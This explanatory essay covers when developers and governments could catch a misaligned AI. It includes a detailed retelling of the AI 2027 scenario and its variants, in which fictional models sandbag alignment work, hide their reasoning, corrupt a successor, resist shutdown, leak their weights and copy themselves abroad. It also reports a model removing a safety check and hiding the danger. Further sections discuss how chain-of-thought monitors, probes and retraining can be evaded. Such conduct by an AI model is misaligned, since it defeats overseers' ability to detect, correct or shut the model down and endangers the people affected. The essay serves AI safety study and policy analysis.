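# Critical decision points in a misaligned-AI scenario: when developers and governments could detect a problem and what they could still do

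## What misalignment is and what makes a moment a decision point

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour diverge from what its developer intended. The divergence can be minor, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, or severe, as when a system works against the people who run it. Researchers worry most about severely misaligned systems that can do their developer's own research, because these could cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably constrain or stop an AI system.

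Before any loss of control, people would have trained the system, tested it, deployed it and monitored it, and at several of these stages somebody could have noticed the problem and acted. The possible responses become fewer and harder to carry out as time passes. A developer can abandon a half-trained model and lose only the computing time, but nobody can simply recall a model that has copied itself onto machines its developer does not control.

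### How developers build and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its developer produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Training sets the weights in two main stages.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model processes a vast quantity of text and code and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Engineers do not program the model's abilities by hand, and they cannot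 easily identify them by inspecting the weights.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights so that the model repeats what scored well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets the model use it. Models also learn to write out a chain of thought, which is text produced while reasoning that people or other models can read. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can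 go back to any it has kept.

The developer then tests the model to measure what it can do, including dangerous things, and to look for bad behaviour. Next, the company's own staff usually start using the model for their code and experiments, often before any public release. The company can release the model by selling access through a website, which it can switch off, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot take back. In practice the stages overlap, because a company can test early checkpoints and keep training a model that already has users.

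### Where unintended goals come from

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights based on the scores its attempts receive. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a programming task, and the grader runs a set of tests on each. One attempt repairs the program and the other rewrites the tests so that they pass, so both score 1. The simplest algorithms scale each attempt's effect on the weights in proportion to its score, so they don't distinguish the repair from the cheat.

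A developer can fix that grader more easily than it can tell which goal a model has learned, because a goal shows only in behaviour and many goals produce the same behaviour in training. If the grader catches every cheat, a model that aims to solve the user's problem and one that aims for the highest score would both submit the repaired program. So would a model with an unrelated aim that had learned during training that good scores protect it from further changes. These models would behave differently only later, in a situation that training did not cover or where nobody was checking. How often training ends in one of the bad cases is an open empirical question that cannot be settled by high scores alone.

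### Mistakes, gaming and scheming

When a model misbehaves, its developer has to work out which of three things has happened, because each needs a different remedy and leaves different evidence.

The model may simply have made a mistake. In that case, its chain of thought shows an honest attempt that went wrong, its errors have no consistent direction, and they occur at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. More training usually helps.

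Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the task's designer did not intend, and a developer who finds it needs better graders. The model's errors tend to raise its score, and it does increasingly better on tests it can see than on tests it cannot. Investigators also find edited test files or answers written directly into the program. The model often describes its plan openly in its chain of thought, since a model that only games its tasks has no particular reason to conceal it.

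Misalignment is especially hard to detect when a system is scheming, meaning that it knowingly hides its aims while working towards them. Such a system may pass every test because doing so serves those aims. A discrepancy could reveal the problem, such as good conduct in tests but different conduct in real work, or a sudden weakness in exactly the skills that would lead the company to restrict the system. A sufficiently capable schemer would suppress those discrepancies too, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test) would make that easier. More training of the same kind might only teach the system to hide its aims better.

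METR's *Progress Report* (2025) illustrates how unequal the evidence is. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. The review directly revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. But that judgement rests largely on the reviewers not finding signs of deliberate underperformance, so METR also drew on OpenAI's answers to a checklist meant to establish that the results were not misleading.

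METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved. Pachocki was more pessimistic in November 2026, predicting that the main current methods of checking for misalignment would degrade further and that evaluation awareness would keep rising (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

### The four parts of a decision point

A decision point is a moment when an identifiable actor has a signal of a problem and a response that will later be unavailable or harder to carry out. It has four parts: the signal, the actor, the available response, and whatever later limits that response.

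In an invented case, a developer is some weeks into reinforcement learning on a coding model. A monitor reads the model's chains of thought, and over one week the share of attempts in which the model plans to alter the tests rises from one in a thousand to one in fifty. This rise is the signal, and the actor is the research lead, who has the authority to halt the run. The lead can stop, return to the checkpoint saved before the rise, fix the grader and train again, which would take two weeks of computing.

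Several things could stop the team from going back to an earlier checkpoint. They may delete old checkpoints to save storage. The cheating may spread to other tasks, so that going back means throwing away more work. Or somebody may, as a quick fix, penalise the model for writing about cheating, which may teach it to keep cheating without writing about it, so that the run looks healthy to the next lead who checks the monitor.

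A moment is not a decision point if the monitor's report goes only to an engineer who cannot stop the run, because there is a signal and a possible response but nobody to make the decision. It is also not a decision point if no option is about to close. The lead then loses little by waiting for better evidence, and probably should wait, since the rise may be a fault in the monitor and two weeks of computing is expensive. When an option is about to close, people have to decide on weak evidence, and the decision point can pass without anyone deciding anything.

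The main decision points, in the order in which a developer and then a government would normally meet them, are these:

| Moment | Actor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The team in charge of the run | Stop and go back, or train on? |
| Before internal use | The company's leadership | May this model work on the company's own research? |
| When an alarm sounds | Staff on duty and the security team | What is happening, and what must stop now? |
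| After a catch | The company's leadership | Repair, restrict, pause or withdraw the model? |
| When a government learns of it | Regulators, security agencies and ministers | What can they verify, and what can they order? |
| After control is lost | Governments, companies and operators of networks and data centres | What can anyone still contain or shut down? |

A real case could skip a row or begin in the middle. A government might hear of a problem from a whistleblower while the model is still in training.

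### How fast "fast" may be

The time between these moments depends on how quickly one model follows another. That increasingly depends on automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such research takes AI from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of writing and that their median dates were somewhat later.

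Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

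METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

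Every forecaster in the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

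Their methods give dates more than a year apart. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat parameter uncertainty. Extrapolating from what AI company staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. This method leaves out any further speed-up from automation, which would make its date too late, but staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors, and reached no firm view on why their earlier model had failed. METR's estimate for one company influenced the forecast more than any other single input, so an error in it would affect much of the rest.

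There is a reasonable case that such an error exists. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for model ability. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's jump may be the same one-off gain arriving later, with AI's help on research playing a much smaller part. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument, since three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. If the gain was a one-off, progress would continue along a steeper straight line, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should curve upwards.

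In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raises a different objection. He compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI can complete there with 80% success. Extrapolations from benchmarks overestimate that length 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, and the AI 2027 scenario overestimates both more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence against predicting dates from benchmark charts, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which concerns a company's pace of progress rather than the length of tasks its models can finish.

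Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He became only somewhat more confident that runaway progress will follow, because shortages of computing power could still slow it down later.

Later in November, a second piece of evidence came from OpenAI's record of its own pretraining. The record uses log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to the fourth, and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

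L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Lower is better. At a loss of 0.7 the model gives the correct token a probability of about one half, on a geometric average.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the average probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

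It is unclear how much weight to give this. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, puts the multiple at four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted. Two broad capability indexes show no break at the same date. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that this can raise test results while loss barely changes. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

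Measurement may also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then released the backlog of improvements around the time of the break. That explains the timing well and would mean the steep stretch is temporary. Anthropic's loss curve also steepened in 2026, though Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear there.

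The difference between the two slopes affects how much time people have to make decisions. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models enter the range between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI would take about eleven months to cross that range at its pace from 2022 to 2025, but about seven weeks at its pace since February 2026.

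## The AI 2027 scenario, decision by decision

The characters in AI 2027 face most of these decision points in about six months, from April to October 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published this forecast in the form of a story in April 2025 with Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the Harvard student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it engaging. Kokotajlo had written a rougher forecast of this kind in 2021. To avoid singling out real companies, they invented a leading American one, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent.

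### A forecast written as a story

AI 2027 went through several drafts, each starting in the present day and working forward month by month to an ending, before the authors scrapped it and started again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The authors wrote the darker ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way that people could stay in control from the same starting point, which they found harder.

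In AI 2027, artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work in general) arrives earlier than the median dates given by Kokotajlo and colleagues, which range from 2028 to 2035. Events up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends. Those of 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, and AI 2027 says they could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. From October 2027, the scenario relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

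Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 is a "scenario forecast", which describes a possible future in detail. Such a scenario can show whether a chain of events is coherent and who would have needed to know what, and when, to interrupt it, but not how probable the chain is. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, there is about a 35% chance that all ten happen, and AI 2027 has far more than ten steps. OpenBrain is fictional, so its conduct is not evidence of how real companies behave.

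AI 2027 is meant as a prediction, and its writers hope it turns out wrong. They reject many of the choices their characters make in both endings, but they think slowing down is the better choice at the point where the endings divide. They later published their recommendations in AI 2040, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

Four models matter to the plot. The speed-up in the table is how many times faster OpenBrain's research on better algorithms goes with AI than it would without it. At a speed-up of 3, one week brings as much of this progress as three weeks would have without AI. AI 2027 attributes the other half of AI progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate.

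| Model | Date in the story | Speed-up | Alignment, as the authors imagine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly aligned, with some flattery |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not working against the company |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Scheming against the company |

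The last column is one hypothesis among several. AI 2027 uses it to make the story concrete and stresses that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have.

### April and May: inconclusive tests and uninformed institutes

In March, before anyone has reason for alarm, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in a form that people cannot read, which makes every later decision harder. A model that reasons in text must pass its intermediate results through tokens, each carrying about 16.6 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. OpenBrain instead feeds the model's internal vectors, each made of several thousand numbers, back into its early layers. This "neuralese" could carry over a thousand times more information per step. Researchers then have to ask the model to summarise its own thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that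 if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be considerably more hopeful.

In April, OpenBrain's safety team has to judge whether Agent-3 is aligned. Early in training the model flatters users, covers up failures and sometimes fabricates data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but the team can't tell from the decline alone whether Agent-3 is becoming honest or getting better at lying.

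The team tries several ways to tell the two apart. It gives Agent-3 the same problem twice, erasing its memory and changing the framing in between, and looks for discrepancies. It sets traps, such as a supposed activist who offers to move the model to an unmonitored computer. It also builds deliberately misaligned models and tries to correct them. The worst of these behave well in training and tests but very differently once deployed, and the team's methods fail to fix them. None of these tests establishes that Agent-3 has the same fault.

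OpenBrain could keep Agent-3 from working on its successor until the team knows more. The company goes ahead because its methods seem to work well enough and it expects doubters to prove otherwise, which they can't do with inconclusive tests. Agent-3 then helps to train and supervise Agent-4. People can no longer easily take over that job, because they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one.

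By May the US President has seen an early version of Agent-3, but the British government's AI institute doesn't know about it. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the institute before deployment, then defined deployment as release outside the company. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 only internally, so the promise doesn't cover it. The British government has staff who could test the model and ministers who could object, but nothing has alerted them to it.

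Few people inside the company know much either. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain restricted knowledge of Agent-2 in January to 200 of its researchers and managers, 10 of whom worked on alignment, and 50 US officials. In May the government requires security clearances, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions because their superiors fear they will talk to the press.

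### August: a plan for a rogue AI

By August the White House accepts that AI is doing most AI research. China stole Agent-2's weights in February, and officials concentrate on staying ahead. They draft plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and hand them to OpenBrain. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. The President asks whether the AIs are on America's side. OpenBrain replies that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient.

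A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. They worry mainly that it would escape and ally with a foreign power. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system that can shut down any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity. Diplomats also outline a treaty under which the United States and China could halt research together, but most officials would rather extend America's lead.

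This plan is poorly suited to the next month's danger, because Agent-4 does not try to escape. It can achieve more by staying where it is and keeping OpenBrain's trust. When suspicious activity turns up in September, nobody uses the shutdown system.

### September: circumstantial evidence

Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain wants it to design Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 and quietly does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

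Agent-3, which tests the new model, Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's weights makes it better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse at everything, so this suggests that the normal copies were holding back and that the noise disrupted the effort. Agent-4 had foreseen such a test and had also underperformed on the tasks it expected the testers to use for comparison, but it guessed the wrong ones. The discovery is therefore partly luck, and AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such a system.

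Probes, which are detectors trained to recognise the internal activity that accompanies bad behaviour, also flag thoughts about deception and AI takeover while Agent-4 does unrelated work. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models indicate that OpenBrain's training would neither remove scheming nor reveal it. But each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation. The probes often raise false alarms, and the experiments show only that OpenBrain could miss a schemer, not that it has one.

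The most worried researchers set out their case in an internal memo. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The leadership is interested, but DeepCent is two months behind, and a pause might give China the lead. Agent-4 stays in service during the debate.

By this time Agent-4 also runs much of the company from day to day, including its cybersecurity. Copies of Agent-3 still read every line of code it writes, but they are less capable than Agent-4 and cannot follow most of its thinking. AI 2027 calculates that if monitoring gets 1% of the computing budget, and the monitor uses a tenth as much compute as Agent-4, it can cover about a tenth of Agent-4's internal computation.

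### October: the leak and the vote

The question reaches the government when a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The security clearances of May were supposed to remove people likely to do this. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the pace of progress and OpenBrain's power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

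The worried researchers urge the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4, arguing that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent, probably by military force, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes to give Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

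The authors wrote both outcomes. In each the committee votes 6–4, so the two futures differ by two people's votes.

### If the committee continues

OpenBrain amends the document that describes how its models should behave and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, but in Kokotajlo and colleagues' account the underlying problem remains, and the leadership is too easily convinced that it has been fixed.

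The retraining rewards a model that schemes more carefully as readily as an honest one, the same problem that left the April tests inconclusive. AI 2027 compares an AI in this position to a teenager who has learned to nod through parental lectures without changing their opinions much. The retraining also removes OpenBrain's evidence of a problem, so the committee can no longer point to anything that looks wrong.

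Better monitoring does not solve the problem either. The older models can read most of Agent-4's research and understand some of it, and they flag some of its lies. When people ask Agent-4 to explain its work, it pretends the work is too hard for them to understand and gives needlessly confusing answers. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores. About ten human alignment researchers are trying to check 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed.

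In November, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally. Because its older models cost more to run than Agent-5, the company leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, the weakest of them. Agent-5 supplies a tool for reading AI thoughts that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign. The committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy, partly because nothing bad has happened since the vote. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly have regained control. The AIs kill almost everyone in mid-2030, and until then there is no visible disaster that might change anyone's mind.

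Agent-4 might not keep to this timetable. In a published response to the scenario, Gatlen, a reader, points out that Agent-4 has its own alignment problem, because Agent-5 might not share its goals. Gatlen gives Agent-4 about a 7% chance of solving this problem well enough within a month. If Agent-4 did not trust its solution, Gatlen sees a 58% chance that it would delay Agent-5 by three months or more. These figures are intuitions, but the argument is reasonable, and such a delay would give people more time to look again for a problem.

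### If the committee slows down

At the start of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but locks the memory bank its copies have used to share thoughts. The copies now have to write to each other in English on the company's messaging system, where older models can read everything. Each copy must also keep up lies that the collective told earlier. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a better lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier detectors because they raised so many false alarms.

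OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and weakens the groupthink. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. All the versions independently give the simplest excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans. When the researchers press for details, the versions' stories begin to contradict one another.

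The team checks these answers with the lie detector and works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved the problem of reading an AI's internal workings. Agent-4 had hidden the solution, which would have helped people align it, so that it could use the method on its successor. This finally persuades the leadership to shut Agent-4 down. AI 2027 remarks that most people would have accepted much less evidence.

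The company restarts Agent-3 and trains a new model, Safer-1. Its developers start from Agent-2's pretraining and make the model reason in English instead of neuralese. They do not train its reasoning to look good, since that would teach it to hide things. Other software rewords the reasoning to break up any secret code, and for large tasks, separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

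Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards mostly the same things as before, but people can now see it plotting. By January 2028 the researchers have used it to develop Safer-2, whose training method produces the intended goals. They find this method by repeatedly building a misaligned model, reading its reasoning to see what went wrong, and trying again.

This slows OpenBrain's research. Safer-1 barely accelerates it 20-fold, whereas Agent-4 could accelerate it 70-fold by then, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain regains the lead only because the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five American competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. This also gives a small committee enormous power, and some members fantasise about using it to take over the world.

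Even so, OpenBrain's two-month lead over China may have been a weaker reason not to stop than the committee thought. In August, before Agent-4 arrived, AIs were speeding up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent. If OpenBrain had gone back to Agent-3, it would have lost its lead gradually, over weeks or months.

A more serious weakness in the plan appears in a footnote. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because unaided humans can hardly keep up with the research and the company believes it can control the old model. But Agent-4 has just tried to corrupt its successor, so the plan works only if the precautions around Safer-1 catch anything Agent-4 might have put there.

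### Would Agent-4 let itself be shut down?

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a reply on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and describes the slowdown ending as containing "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Gatlen is less definite but also doubts that OpenBrain could monitor and shut down Agent-4, and thinks it would have no chance of doing so with Agent-5.

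In an online discussion of the scenario, a reader objected that a system this capable should have acted before the committee could lock its memory. A co-author had already considered this objection and left the story unchanged for several reasons. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at company politics. Hacking its way out while people were gathering evidence would have been very risky. The committee might also have made its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it, then cut the connection before it could respond. Finally, the race ending already covers the possibility that Agent-4 could have talked its way out of trouble, so the objection only makes the slowdown ending less likely.

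The reader still doubted that engineers could plan, write and test the change that locks the memory without Agent-4 noticing, since Agent-4 runs the company's security. The reader also argued that waiting was risky for Agent-4, which could instead have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked embarrassing information about committee members who favoured caution. The author replied that players in the tabletop exercises had tried none of these. He accepted that all three were plausible, was unsure that they were low-risk, and called the objection the best the team had received.

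The reader's argument is stronger. Ten people can make a decision in secret by meeting in a room without computers, but carrying it out in secret is much harder when Agent-4 guards the network. A company could solve this by preparing the disconnection in advance and keeping the controls away from the model, but OpenBrain does neither in the story. Kokotajlo later conceded the point, calling it a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

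### The same crisis with three close competitors

He made this concession in his comments on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a second scenario that drops the clean shutdown. The new scenario also addresses a complaint that Gatlen and others had made about the first. Alexander had defended having a single leading company by arguing that when progress is very fast, a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in ability. Gatlen replied that DeepCent should then have fallen hopelessly behind too. In the new scenario, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain.

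Competition pushes the companies to release powerful models sooner, which leads to a warning shot. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software of its medication dispensers. To make the program faster, the model removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The model's records show that it had identified the danger and did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Congress requires AI companies to hand over their models' weights for government testing.

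Agent-4 appears in September, as before, and prepares for being discovered. When OpenBrain's researchers circulate their memo at the end of the month, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the evidence of the theft. The memo leaks on 10 October. OpenBrain locks the shared memory, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under government supervision.

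The officials isolate copies of both models and give them complete records of each other's work. This resembles the questioning that exposed Agent-4 in the slowdown ending, but here Agent-4 has already altered its logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but they conclude that a scheming model this capable could probably resist retraining, so they rule out repair. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4 because it is more likely than not misaligned.

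The government makes the right decision despite imperfect evidence and its fear of losing to China, but about three weeks too late. Agent-4 is already running in China, and before DeepCent freezes it there, it copies itself to other data centres around the world. In November it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen countries start using it. The last date on which a shutdown order would have worked was in September, when only people at OpenBrain knew of the problem.

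People come out of this better than in the race ending. Elara-3 is aligned, and it agrees to a settlement that leaves Earth to humans and gives the misaligned AIs three quarters of the rest of the universe. That result depends on more than competition, because the scenario's main author also assumed that alignment is somewhat easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in AI 2027. He admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo thought the sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty was a little too fast and optimistic, and suggested that the United States might have kept racing or that there might have been a world war.

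## Warning signs during training and whether to stop the run

A developer can deal with a misaligned model most easily while still training it. No customer relies on the model yet, staff have not built their work around it, and abandoning it means losing computing time and perhaps a few weeks. In AI 2027, OpenBrain could have abandoned Agent-4 this easily before September, but by October the model was running much of the company.

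A model in training can still do damage, because reinforcement learning often lets it run code and use tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hardly anyone has used a model at this stage, so the team training it has little evidence beyond what it can count, read and measure during the run.

### What the team can see

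Reward hacking is the easiest warning sign to measure. The team can show the model some of the tests for each programming task and hide the rest. If an early checkpoint passes 90% of the visible tests and 86% of the hidden ones, and a later one passes 98% and 70%, the score used in training has gone up while the programs have got worse.

The main reason to treat this as more than a quality problem is a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the study followed models from pretraining through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real production training. Models that found ways to cheat on those tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because a narrow fault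 in training changes the model's behavior much more widely.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for the same effect outside a company's production training and found some of it. So a rise in cheating is a reason to test the model for quite different faults, such as lying about its work, before continuing the run.

A count of the times a model cheats in training includes only the kinds of cheating that developers thought to look for. If the count falls, the model may be cheating less or hiding it better, and OpenBrain's safety team could not tell which was true of Agent-3. A scheming model that wants good scores for its own reasons may never cheat, so it would not show up in the count.

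The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, unlike a count of finished attempts. A second AI model usually reads it, because a large run produces far too much text for people to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions, in sequence, that must all hold for this monitoring to work, and proposes an indicator for each. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which fails if the monitor is too weak, if it colludes with the model it is watching, or if the model evades it. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest failed condition in the sequence shows where the monitoring first failed, which helps a team decide what to repair. An innocent-looking transcript is still weak evidence that the model has no harmful plan, because the model may have done the important thinking without writing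 it down.

Changes between checkpoints are a third signal. The team gives each saved copy of the model the same questions and tasks and looks for changes in behavior. Detecting a small change takes many trials. If one checkpoint lies in 2% of 1,000 trials and the next in 3%, the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 10,000 trials each, the same difference is about 4.5 standard errors and almost certainly real.

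Running more trials does not help if they are the wrong kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Once staff began to use it, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which short questions would never reveal.

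The last signal comes from probes, also called activation classifiers, which look for signs of bad behaviour inside the model. Researchers train them on examples of good and bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company runs such classifiers on every token its monitored models produce. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which are slower and use more computing power, to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

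The slower stages are necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. If 100 of a million attempts are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. OpenBrain's leaders could discount the probes on Agent-4 for this reason. A probe also detects patterns like those in its training data, and may miss kinds of deception that its makers didn't include.

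### Reasoning is becoming harder to read

Of the four signals, developers have relied most on the chain of thought, and it is getting weaker. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, warned that oversight could degrade as models improved. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

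凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. This shows that a model can now do much more thinking than a monitor can see. It does not show that Astra conceals anything, because the experiment tested mathematics, not plotting.

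In another experiment, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. They did so only when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

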